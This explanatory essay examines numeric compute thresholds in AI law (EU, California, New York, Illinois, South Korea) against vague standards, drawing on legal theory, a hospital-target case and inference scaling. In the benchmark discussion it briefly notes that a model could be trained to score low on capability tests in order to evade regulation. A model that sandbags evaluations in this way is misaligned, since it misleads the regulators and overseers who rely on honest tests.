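# Turning vague standards into numeric thresholds in AI regulation

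## Vague standards, numeric rules and the AI thresholds now in law

A numeric threshold is a value in a law or policy, such as a speed, age, dose or yearly revenue, at which legal treatment changes. Since 2023 lawmakers have set such thresholds for artificial intelligence, most of them based on the amount of arithmetic used to build a model. In California, a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) takes on duties that a company just under that figure does not have. Lawmakers care about how capable or dangerous a model is, but that is hard to determine in advance, so they chose a measure that developers can count.

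The choice between vague standards and numeric rules is much older than AI. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer compared the instruction "drive safely" with a sign reading "Speed Limit 55", and *The governance misspecification problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, applies the comparison to AI regulation. In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, Schauer (1991) imagines a police officer in both situations. With a 55 mph limit, she may ticket only drivers above 55. She measures speeds but has no say over what speed is unlawful or which speeders have a good excuse. Told only to "ensure safe driving", she has to decide what is safe for each driver, given the road and the weather.

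"Drive safely" is a standard, a legal test in general terms that someone applies by judgment after the fact. "Speed Limit 55" is a numeric rule, which someone applies by comparing a measured quantity with a threshold that everyone knows beforehand, in this case 55. Speed is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for danger, which is what the rule is meant to limit.

A rule based on a proxy can be over-inclusive, catching cases its purpose does not require, as when a driver doing 60 on an empty, dry motorway breaks a limit of 55 but endangers nobody. It can also be under-inclusive, missing cases its purpose does require, as when a driver doing 50 in thick fog obeys the limit but may kill someone. Schauer's own example is a minimum driving age of sixteen, which lawmakers adopt knowing that it errs both ways. In Schauer's view, a rule exists only if people follow it even in these cases. An officer who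 lets every safe speeder go is applying the standard "drive safely" and using 55 only as a rule of thumb.

A speed limit is an imperfect measure of safe driving, but it is far easier to obey and enforce consistently than an instruction to drive safely. *The governance misspecification problem* accepts that this advantage often outweighs the misfit, but it also documents cases where the misfit made the law fail. Nevada's 2011 statute on driverless cars, the first in the United States, defined "autonomous vehicle" so broadly that it covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal and replace it. Congress wrote too narrow a definition in 1992, when it imposed royalties on equipment for making digital copies of music but left out recordings on computer hard drives. The law was obsolete within six years, and a federal court held that no royalties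 were due on an early MP3 player because it copied from hard drives.

### Gaming, ossification and drift

Those laws fitted badly more or less from the start. A number can also fit well at first and go wrong later.

Gaming a rule means changing the measured quantity, or how it is measured, without serving the rule's purpose. For example, a driver may brake for a speed camera and accelerate once past it, so the camera records a legal speed but the road is no safer.

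Ossification means that a number stays in force after the facts behind it have changed, because revising it is slow or costly. Suppose a council sets a speed limit of 55 on a country road, and ten years later a school opens beside the road. The whole council agrees that 55 is now too fast, but a new limit needs a traffic survey, a consultation and a vote, so the limit stays at 55.

Drift is a growing gap between what a rule's number catches and what the rule is for, whatever the cause. Suppose a town bars vehicles over three tonnes from a residential street to keep lorries out. As batteries replace fuel tanks, family cars grow heavier, until the limit excludes residents' cars too. Rules written in words also drift. *The governance misspecification problem* observes that the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's rule, "no vehicles in the park", covers a different set of objects than it did before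 electric wheelchairs and drones existed.

Gaming is done by the people under the rule, while ossification is the rulemaker's failure to act. Drift is the resulting gap between the rule and its purpose, but it can also open without either. Nobody made cars heavier to get around the speed limit, and the gap would appear even in a town that reviewed its signs every year. These problems need different remedies. A camera that measures average speed over a mile stops drivers from evading the limit by braking briefly, but it doesn't correct a limit that is too high for the school.

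### What a FLOP is

Most AI thresholds are set in terms of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, with a fixed procedure for combining them with input text. In the first and usually longest stage of training, software feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjusts the parameters to make the prediction slightly better. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Nearly all of the computation is multiplication and addition, and the total grows with the size of the model and the amount of text.

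Each such step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. "Floating-point" refers to how computers store numbers. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act describes a floating-point number as a whole number of fixed precision scaled by an exponent, much like scientific notation.

The 10^26 threshold is ten times the 10^25 threshold, although the exponents make them look closer together. A single chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 317 years to reach 10^25 operations and about 3,170 years to reach 10^26. Ten thousand of these chips running without a pause would need about 12 days and 116 days, respectively.

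A FLOP count is a total number of operations, but people confuse it with FLOPS, with a capital S, which measures operations *per second*. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes the Korean threshold as 10^26 operations per second. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, correctly describes it as cumulative compute. Reaching 10^26 operations per second would take a hundred billion of the chips described above, so a rule with that threshold would not apply to any AI system.

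Lawmakers base thresholds on the number of operations used to train a model because assessing its capabilities directly could come too late. *Recital 111*, in the preamble to the EU's AI Act, calls this training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and acknowledges that people may understand a model's full capabilities better once it is on the market. Compute is therefore a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and either proxy can fail. The European Commission accepts in a question-and-answer page that some models below its threshold may also pose systemic risks, for example through their reach or through scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps.

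### The thresholds in December 2026

Three of the five laws below are in force, and the other two, in New York and Illinois, take effect on 1 January 2027. All five numbers are triggers, meaning thresholds that start duties when a developer crosses them. None is a red line, meaning a threshold that nobody may cross, or that they may cross only after meeting a stated condition.

| Law | Number | Phrase it stands for | What crossing it does | Date of effect |
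|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | "High-impact capabilities", the mark of "systemic risk" | Creates a presumption of systemic risk; the provider must notify the Commission and takes on extra duties to test the model, reduce risks and report incidents | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; heavier tier above $500 million in yearly revenue | "At the frontier of artificial intelligence development"; "well-resourced" | Transparency reports and incident reports; in the heavier tier, also a public safety framework that the developer must follow | 1 January 2026 |
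| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations, as in California; heavier tier for large developers | "Frontier" model | Disclosures and incident reports; in the heavier tier, also a public safety framework | 1 January 2027 (not yet in force) |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations; heavier tier above $500 million in yearly revenue | "Frontier" developer | Disclosures; in the heavier tier, also a safety framework and independent audits | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 (not yet in force) |
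| South Korea AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP | "High-performance" AI | Safety measures under Article 32 of the Act | 22 January 2026 |

A model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train falls under the European presumption and outside every other row.

The EU amended its AI Act in 2026 but did not change the 10^25 threshold. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation of 8 July, changes Articles 50 and 56 but not Article 51, which contains the threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which follows the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, still includes both the threshold and the Commission's power to revise it. The rules for general-purpose models date from August 2025, according to the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025), but enforcement began a year later. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*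 (2026) reports that the Commission has since been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

The European text defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. That bar rises whenever somebody releases a better model, but the 10^25 compute threshold stays fixed, so the two diverge over time. *The governance misspecification problem* predicts that compute thresholds in general will err in both directions at once. Cheaper computing will let more developers cross the threshold, including some whose models are by then unremarkable, while better algorithms will allow more capable models to stay below it. The paper gives the example of a simple image classifier that cost $1,000 to train to 93% accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

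In the United States, the figure of 10^26 first appeared in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which imposed reporting requirements on models trained with more than 10^26 operations until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition. The order set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA, evidently because its drafters were more worried about these models' subject matter than their size. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

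California revived the 10^26 threshold in September 2025. Its statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), states unusually clearly what its numbers stand for. It directs a state department to advise every year on whether the definitions still pick out models "at the frontier" and developers who are "well-resourced". The statute measures resources by revenue, which is a loose proxy, since a start-up with billions from investors and few sales falls in the lighter tier. The legislature also conceded that the law may cover too little, finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

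A statute can include numbers and still set a standard rather than a numeric rule. SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" partly by harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage, but the risk must also be "foreseeable and material", and no instrument measures that.

New York and Illinois largely copied California. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* recounts that New York's bill originally combined 10^26 operations with a training cost above $100 million, and that the final version adopted California's definition of a covered model. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the bill put broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". The bill already contained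 two precise numbers, so she was presumably objecting to vague duties. Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models* describes the two tiers that resulted.

Illinois requires developers in the heavier tier to hire independent auditors, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini calls a first for a state AI law. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* estimates that the Illinois thresholds cover only a handful of developers today and may cover more as computing gets cheaper. California also has to decide which companies to cover, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a November report on carrying out SB 53, which lists this among the design decisions the state now faces.

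The South Korean figure calls for slight caution because Cooley takes it from the public notice of the draft enforcement decree. In December 2025 the science ministry said it would finalise the decree largely as drafted and promised to suspend fines temporarily, according to Yoo (2025) in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. The Act and the decree took effect together on 22 January 2026 (International Trade Administration, *South Korea AI Basic Act*).

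California's threshold is also more rigid than the European one. Schauer treats rules and case-by-case judgment as the ends of a scale, and California's definition sits near the rule end because a general-purpose model above 10^26 is a frontier model regardless of its capabilities. The European threshold creates a presumption, which a provider may contest by showing that its model's capabilities pose no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission may also designate a model that falls below the threshold. Schauer observes that people tend to receive these two kinds of correction differently. Admitting a guide dog to a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" sign looks like a small liberty, while reading the same sign to exclude bears and pigs looks like a larger claim of authority.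 The AI Act expressly gives the Commission this larger authority.

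## Deciding whether to use a number and what crossing it does

Setting a number takes longer than writing a vague phrase, because somebody has to gather evidence, choose a quantity and defend a value before the first case comes up. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) compares rules, such as numeric thresholds, with vaguer standards, partly by when this work is done. Rules usually take more work to create, but standards usually take more work each time somebody uses them, since a company has to figure out what the standard requires and a court or regulator later has to decide whether the company was right.

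Rules therefore suit cases that are frequent and similar. Drivers speed millions of times a year in much the same way, so the effort of choosing a speed limit is small per case. A dispute that arises once in twenty years, on facts nobody foresaw, isn't worth writing a rule for.

For example, suppose a rule costs 10 million to write and 0.1 million to apply to each case, while a standard costs 1 million to write and 1 million per case. After *n* cases the rule has cost 10 + 0.1*n* million and the standard 1 + *n* million, so they break even at ten cases, when each has cost 11 million. After three cases the standard is cheaper, at 4 million against 10.3 million, but after a hundred the rule is cheaper, at 20 million against 101 million.

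Now suppose the subject changes so fast that lawmakers must rewrite the rule every two years at full cost, while the standard's wording stays the same. Over ten years they write the rule five times, for a total of 50 million, and the rule is cheaper than the standard only if at least 55 cases arise in that time. If lawmakers instead keep the rule's structure and change only its value, at 2 million per revision, 19 cases are enough.

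Frontier AI models change quickly and few companies build the most advanced ones. Both facts favor standards, but the choice also depends on how many decisions each company needs. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, counted "only a handful" of these companies, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. If five companies each need one decision a year, there are 50 cases in ten years and, with full rewriting, the standard costs slightly less than the rule, at 51 million against 55 million. But if each company releases three models a year and every model needs its own decision, there are 150 cases, and the rule costs 65 million against 151 million for the standard.

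The number of decisions also depends on the part of the law. Thousands of companies and university groups train models, and each needs to know whether a frontier AI law applies to it. Nearly all of them are so far below 10^26 operations that they can tell immediately, whereas a law that covered "advanced models" without defining them would leave many guessing. Only the few developers above the threshold need to decide whether a particular model's safeguards are good enough, and the answer changes as models and safeguards change. Kaplow's argument therefore supports using a number to decide who is covered and more general words for much of what they must do. California's law roughly follows this approach. It defines a frontier model numerically and has the larger developers write their own safety frameworks.

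Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to comply with a law if they can easily find out what it requires before they act. This favours compute thresholds for duties that begin before or during training, because developers can estimate a model's compute beforehand and others can verify the figure afterwards. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists both among the advantages of compute as a regulatory measure.

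### The case for a standard

Defenders of standards deny the cost comparison's assumption that the rule and the standard would produce equally good results. Julia Black (2007), in *Principles based regulation*, examined how the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, relied on eleven broad "principles", which were standards in the sense used here.

Black compares a simple numeric rule with a standard as ways of telling a firm to carry out its customers' orders promptly. The rule might require the firm to execute every order of under 10,000 securities within one business day. It is easy to apply, but it can work against customers who would get a better price if the firm spread the order over several days, and a firm could evade it by combining small orders until the total passes 10,000. The standard would require the firm to pay due regard to customers' interests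 and treat them fairly. The standard fits the purpose and is hard to evade, but it is clear only if the firm and the regulator already agree on what fairness means.

Black's third option is a detailed rule that keeps the one-day deadline and adds definitions and exceptions. It may fit the purpose better than the simple number, but it is harder to apply, and she thinks it leaves just as much room for evasion because any list has gaps. Drafters are often tempted to add exceptions when a number fits badly, and these drawbacks are a reason to consider a standard first.

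The FSA's campaign on treating customers fairly shows both the strength of standards and their cost. The regulator got firms to re-examine how they designed financial products, an area it had largely left alone, without writing any new rules. Black thinks the cost to the industry must have been very significant, and she found it unclear how anyone would measure whether firms had achieved the outcomes the FSA wanted.

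After the financial crisis, many people blamed principles-based regulation for trusting firms too much. Black notes in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (2010) that detailed rules had not done particularly well either. She also explains that standards can turn into rules when the regulator punishes every minor misreading, because firms then demand precise instructions to protect themselves. A lenient regulator has to rely on firms' good faith, and Black accepts that clear numeric rules work better against firms that neither know the law nor wish to follow it. Her earlier paper, *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (2008), argues that principles-based regulation can help to build trust but cannot work unless some trust already exists.

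Schuett and colleagues propose regulating in stages. At first, governments would impose general duties, such as reducing risks to an acceptable level, while supervising developers closely and urgently hiring experts. As good practice settles and regulators learn more, the law would move towards specific rules. Even in the first stage, governments could specify what information developers must report and use a compute threshold as an initial filter, after which a risk assessment would determine any further duties.

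This advice depends on seven stated assumptions, two of which are in some tension. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, so the trust that Black thinks necessary may be missing. They would make up for it with supervision, and even suggest placing some regulators permanently in developers' offices. But they also assume that regulators currently lack expertise and information. They respond that judging a company's safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, is much easier than writing detailed rules in advance. That is plausible, because an examiner can ask about a system that already exists, while someone drafting rules has to foresee future ones. But this approach still requires examiners, and if a government enacts general duties and never hires anyone to judge compliance, a crude number that an outsider can check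 may protect the public better.

### A number that hospitals gamed and that still helped

Critics of numeric targets expect people to meet the number and neglect its purpose. England's emergency departments provide unusually good evidence of how much harm this does. From 2004, public hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival, and the government lowered the figure to 95% in November 2010. Managers could lose their jobs over poor results. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid about $300 for every patient who had stayed more than four hours, compared with the roughly $140 it earned per patient on average.

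Hospitals responded to the four-hour threshold. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) examined 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013 and found a very large spike in departures just before four hours. Economists call such a cluster on the favourable side of a threshold *bunching*. Data from a major American hospital showed no such spike.

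The target applied everywhere at once, and no systematic records of waiting times exist from before 2004, so the researchers had no unaffected group or period to compare with. Instead, they estimated the target's effect from the shape of the spike. They fitted a smooth curve to the stays shorter than 180 minutes and longer than 400, where they assumed the target had no effect, and extended it across the gap to estimate how many patients would have left at each point without the target. The surplus of departures before four hours matched the shortage after it, so they treated the surplus as patients whose departure the hospital had brought forward. These patients left 59 minutes earlier on average. Across everyone in the 180-to-400-minute range, the average reduction was 21 minutes.

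Estimating the effect on deaths was harder because patients who stay longer tend to be sicker. Moving some of them into the under-four-hours group would raise that group's death rate even if their treatment stayed the same. Gruber and colleagues therefore calculated the death rate they would expect for the new mix of patients if care had not changed, and compared it with the actual rate. Deaths were 14% lower than expected within 30 days and 3% lower within a year.

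The calculation assumes that the patients hospitals hurried through resembled those who still stayed beyond four hours. The two groups matched on age and arrival by ambulance. The hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories, but any bias from this difference would make the estimated benefit too small.

Hospitals also gamed the time limit. Admissions to hospital wards rose by about 12% among the patients affected, and government payments for inpatient care rose by roughly 5%. The additional admissions involved no significant inpatient treatment, so many were probably made just to meet the limit. Outright falsification seems to have been rare. The researchers looked for suspicious patterns in the last digits of recorded times and estimated that hospitals had miscoded less than 1% of records.

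Those admissions probably did not save the lives. The fall in deaths was larger among groups of patients whose waits fell more, but it did not vary with how much the target raised admissions. In their VoxEU summary, the researchers call this strong evidence that shorter waits explain the fall, but caution that the comparison is not causal. Their method also holds staffing and computer systems fixed, so it measures the effect of the four-hour incentive and excludes any gains from hiring and new equipment when the target arrived.

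A long wait can itself harm a patient, so a doctor who hurried only to meet the time limit was often helping anyway. Training compute is different because the computation itself harms nobody. A developer that cuts a training run to just under 10^26 operations makes the public safer only if the model also becomes less dangerous, and it might not if the developer uses a better algorithm. Anyone who cites the hospital result to defend a numeric threshold should therefore check whether the easiest way to meet that threshold also reduces the harm.

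### Presumption, trigger or prohibition

How much a number's errors matter also depends on what happens when someone crosses it. The law can presume that the case is dangerous and let the person concerned prove otherwise, which is a *rebuttable presumption*. Such a presumption may also start duties, but "trigger" here means a threshold that imposes duties without giving the person that chance, like California's 10^26 threshold. The law can also forbid the activity altogether, as a speed limit does and as some people propose for AI.

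The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and it lets the Commission designate models below that threshold that the presumption misses. Article 52 requires the provider of a model above the threshold to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Since developers plan large training runs in advance, they may have to notify the Commission before training ends.

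Along with the notification, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. It has to supply the evidence, and if the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the classification stands. A company may find this awkward, since it could have to argue that an expensive model is less capable than its cost suggests.

The Commission has to justify designating a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII gives the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. Under one criterion, the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. A provider with new and detailed reasons can ask the Commission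 to reconsider a designation after six months.

Such exits cost money, because every contested case needs the same kind of judgment as a standard. In the invented example, applying the rule cost 0.1 million per case and applying the standard cost 1 million. If one developer in ten contests its classification, the rule's average cost per case rises to 0.2 million, still well below the standard's. If every developer contests, it rises to 1.1 million, and the rule no longer saves money on individual cases. A presumption therefore works best when its number is right often enough that few developers contest it.

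| Effect of crossing the number | Harmless model above it | Dangerous model below it |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuttable presumption, with a power to designate | The developer pays to contest the classification or accepts the duties | No extra duties until the regulator notices the model and designates it |
| Trigger without an exit | The developer pays for unnecessary tests, reports and safeguards | No duties under that law until lawmakers change the number or definition |
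| Prohibition | The public and the developer lose whatever the model would have provided | The developer may lawfully go ahead with what the law was meant to stop |

These costs can differ widely, as a second set of invented figures shows. Suppose that missing one dangerous model leads to 1 billion in harm that either duties or a ban would have prevented. Suppose also that unnecessary duties cost the developer of a harmless model 2 million, while banning the model would destroy 500 million in value. Wrongly imposing duties on 500 harmless models would then cost as much as missing one dangerous model, as would wrongly banning two.

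A right to rebut helps a developer whose model is wrongly caught only when arguing costs less than complying. If a developer would have to spend 3 million on evidence to escape duties worth 2 million, it will sensibly accept the wrong classification. Small companies may do so even when arguing would be cheaper in the long run, because they have to pay for lawyers and tests up front. Similarly, the power to designate a dangerous model helps only if the regulator finds the model before the harm occurs.

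A lawmaker with a crude measure should attach modest consequences to it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using compute as a filter that prompts further scrutiny, not as an end in itself. If crossing a threshold triggers only an additional test and a report, lawmakers can set it low and accept that it will cover many harmless models, because the burden is tolerable. Banning models above the same threshold would require much better evidence that they are dangerous.

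## Choosing the quantity to measure

American law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million in any part a child can reach. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, mentions this limit as a threshold on a property of the product itself. Lead content is a nearly ideal quantity to measure because lead itself poisons the child. The manufacturer can measure it before selling any toys, an outside laboratory can check the result, and the test is cheap compared with a production run. The only way to lower the figure is to remove lead, which makes the toy safer.

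A good quantity tracks the risk, is known early, can be checked by outsiders, is cheap to measure, and is hard to change without changing the risk. It should be known early because a developer that learns only after release that a law covers its model can't go back and handle the training data differently. Outsiders should be able to check it because companies that decide for themselves whether they are covered may all conclude that they aren't. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York policy on AI as a warning of this.

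No measure of an AI model works as well as lead content does. Heim and Koessler (2024) rated eleven candidate measures in *Training Compute Thresholds*. The rows below for compute, users and benchmarks largely follow their ratings. They didn't rate cost, revenue or research spending, so those rows are rougher judgments.

| Quantity | Tracks the risk | Known early | Outsiders can check | Cheap to measure | Costly to change without changing the risk |
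|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium: more compute usually means more capability | Yes: developers plan it before training | High, with access to computing records | High | High for a given training method; better methods need less |
| Training cost | Low to medium: also depends on chip prices | Yes: developers budget for it | Medium: needs accounts and prices | Medium: hardware is often shared between projects | Medium: cheaper chips lower the cost but not the danger |
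| Company revenue | Low: sales say little about a model | Yes: from last year's accounts | High where accounts are audited | High | Medium to high: companies want sales, but can split up |
| AI research spending | Medium: shows who is at the frontier, but not which model is dangerous | Yes: from budgets | Medium | Medium: someone must decide which spending counts | Medium: companies can relabel spending |
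| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | No: usually known only after release | Medium | High, except for models people download | High |
| Benchmark results | Medium to high | Only after training has begun | Medium | Medium | Low to medium: a developer can aim for a low score |

The measures closest to harm tend to become available late. The number of users, for example, is useful for judging how many people a faulty model could affect, and the EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. But a thief can steal a dangerous model before it has any users, and a developer that lets people download its model may never learn how many run it.

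Benchmarks, which are standard tests with numerical scores, measure capability more directly than compute does, and companies' own safety policies rely on capability tests. But benchmarks are a poor way to decide which developers a law covers. Testers can show far more easily that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, and a developer that wants to avoid regulation can choose convenient tests or train the model to do badly on them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous properties if finding one would bring them under regulation. Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts unseen text, is harder to manipulate than a benchmark score, but it is also unknown before training.

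Experts disagree about which of these measures outsiders can check. Bommasani and colleagues think outsiders can rerun a benchmark, while checking compute may require monitoring a developer's computers. Heim and Koessler consider compute easier to verify, because a cloud provider can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model or its data. Which measure is easier to check depends on who is checking. A university researcher with access to a model can repeat a benchmark but can't inspect billing records. A regulator can demand those records, but they help less when a company such as Google trains on its own machines.

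### The case for training compute

Compute is the only quantity in the table that is reasonably good on every test. The argument for it starts with *scaling laws*, the experimental finding that a model's prediction errors fall steadily as developers increase training compute along with data and parameters. Models that predict better can usually do more, and more capable models can usually cause more harm, whether through misuse or because people depend on them.

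The links from compute to prediction error, from error to capability and from capability to risk are all imperfect. Suppose each has a correlation of 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. If the errors at each step are unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, and compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk. Heim and Koessler accept this weakness and call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

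Supporters of compute thresholds argue that the alternatives are worse when a regulator first needs to know which models to examine. Developers can estimate compute before training, and they can't easily get under a threshold by using less, because with the same training method a smaller run produces a weaker model. A compute threshold also exempts small developers, because reaching it is expensive. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips cost about $7 million for 10^25 operations and about $70 million for 10^26.

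Compute can also flag dangers that nobody has thought to test for, because a compute threshold brings in any unusually large model for a closer look, while a benchmark measures only the abilities its designers had in mind. Abilities can appear suddenly as training compute grows. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes how early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until training reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, when performance jumped. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right. Even if they are correct, the jumps still matter to a regulator, because an attack plan may be harmless until every part of it is right.

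Heim and Koessler would use compute as an "initial filter" that triggers notification, capability tests and risk assessments. Compute could also justify a few precautions, such as protecting a model from theft, that the developer could drop if they proved unnecessary. The choice of safeguards would depend on the tests and assessments, not on compute alone. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* likewise argues that compute should not be the sole ground for allowing or forbidding a model's release.

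The filter saves a great deal of testing. Suppose that developers release 1,000 general-purpose models in a year, that 20 exceed the threshold, and that testing a model thoroughly costs 1 million. Testing only those 20 costs 20 million instead of 1 billion, a saving of 980 million. If missing a dangerous model leads to 1 billion in harm, as in the earlier invented example, the filter is worth using as long as it misses fewer than 0.98 dangerous models a year that testing would have caught. Transformer argues that start-ups would suffer most without a filter, since each would have to pay for tests on models that almost certainly pose no such danger.

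A published number also avoids guesswork about undefined terms. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly using "unspecified criteria" to prevent releases of frontier models.

### The case against it

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls current compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her main evidence is that small models keep overtaking large ones, thanks to better data and training methods. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Another 8-billion-parameter model, Aya 23, beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On a public leaderboard she examined, a growing number of models above 13 billion parameters scored below the best model under that size.

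These comparisons count parameters, but compute also depends on how much text a model is trained on. If the smaller models were trained on much more text, the gap in compute may be narrower than the gap in size. Hooker's broader point still holds, because cleaner data and better methods reduce the operations needed for a given result.

Hooker recommends replacing compute as the sole measure with an index that combines several measures of performance. An index would be harder to game than a single benchmark, but it would require test results, so a developer could not know before training whether the law would apply. Someone would also have to decide how much weight to give each component.

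Compute thresholds can also miss dangerous specialised models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program that normally avoids toxic molecules. When its users reversed that goal, it found tens of thousands of toxic candidates in under six hours, including known chemical agents. A general threshold of 10^26, or even 10^25, would not catch such programs.

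In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 Hyperdimensional essay, Dean Ball objects that developers would economise on compute even without regulation, and that a threshold gives them more reason to do so. He contrasts AI developers with American banks, which face stricter rules as they get larger. Banks generally want to grow, so few would shrink just to escape the rules, but every AI developer wants to get the same result with less compute because compute costs money. As an example of how fast the savings come, Ball describes a Cohere model that beat the original GPT-4 a year later with about one-eighteenth of the parameters.

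Heim and Koessler would call this progress rather than evasion, since a developer that cuts compute without improving its methods gets a weaker model. Both arguments hold, because a developer can't avoid the threshold in the short term without losing capability, but after several years of better methods it can build an equally capable model below the threshold.

The most advanced models can still exceed a compute threshold even as training methods improve. The compute used to train leading models grew about fourfold a year from 2010 while methods were also improving, so leading developers evidently used much of the compute they saved for larger runs. The models most likely to fall below the threshold are those of companies behind the leaders, which can reach last year's abilities with less compute. How serious this is depends on whether those abilities are dangerous.

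### Reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI trained it to do this through *reinforcement learning*, in which software rewards a model for good results and adjusts it to produce more of them. The release weakened the case for measuring training compute in two ways.

A developer can gain a lot of capability from training that comes after the first, text-prediction stage and uses far less compute. OpenAI's o1-mini, a much smaller version of o1, outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would almost certainly have fallen below a threshold of 10^26 operations. Later training has also grown as a share of total compute. Heim and Koessler had advised counting only the first stage, partly because the fine-tuning that follows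 usually used about 1% as much compute. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers put later training at 10 to 20% of the total. A rule can count these later operations too, as the EU's does, but each one may add more capability than an operation in the first stage.

*Distillation*, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, widens the gap further. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists it among ways to get comparable capabilities with much less compute.

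The other problem would remain even if regulators counted training perfectly. Running a finished model to produce an answer is called *inference*, and a model like o1 often does better when it uses more computation on each question. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for how much this helps:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

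A model trained with 10^24 operations is well below every threshold in the laws described earlier. If it uses 10,000 times its normal computation on a question, that adds four orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Under the formula, each one counts as 0.7 orders of magnitude of pretraining, the text-prediction stage, so the model performs roughly like one trained with 10^26.8, or about 6 × 10^26, operations. The research behind the formula gives a range of 0.5 to 1 for this factor, and even 0.5 would bring the model to 10^26.

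If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer at 10,000 times the price costs $100. Few people would pay that for everyday questions, but it would hardly deter someone planning a serious cyberattack. The formula also overstates the gains from more inference in some cases. Ord notes that many techniques for using more inference reach a plateau, and that the gains are largest for tasks such as mathematics and programming, where the model or its user can check an answer. However, developers were raising the plateaus quickly, and OpenAI showed its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini.

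Some commentators concluded that training compute was no longer a useful measure. Caputo (2025) saw increasing evidence that the era of scaling up pretraining was ending, with serious consequences for rules that assumed it would continue. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses pretraining compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong, because reinforcement learning and inference have grown in relative importance, but still describes pretraining compute as important. That view fits using compute as a filter better than abandoning it.

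The law does not yet reflect this change. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) compares the EU's AI Act, the revoked American executive order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and finds that none attaches an obligation to inference. It leaves out California, New York, Illinois and South Korea, but their thresholds also count training compute. Developers of models above a threshold may still have to consider risks that arise in use, as they do under the EU's requirement to assess and reduce systemic risks. The gap is mainly below the threshold, where heavy use of a smaller model triggers no obligations.

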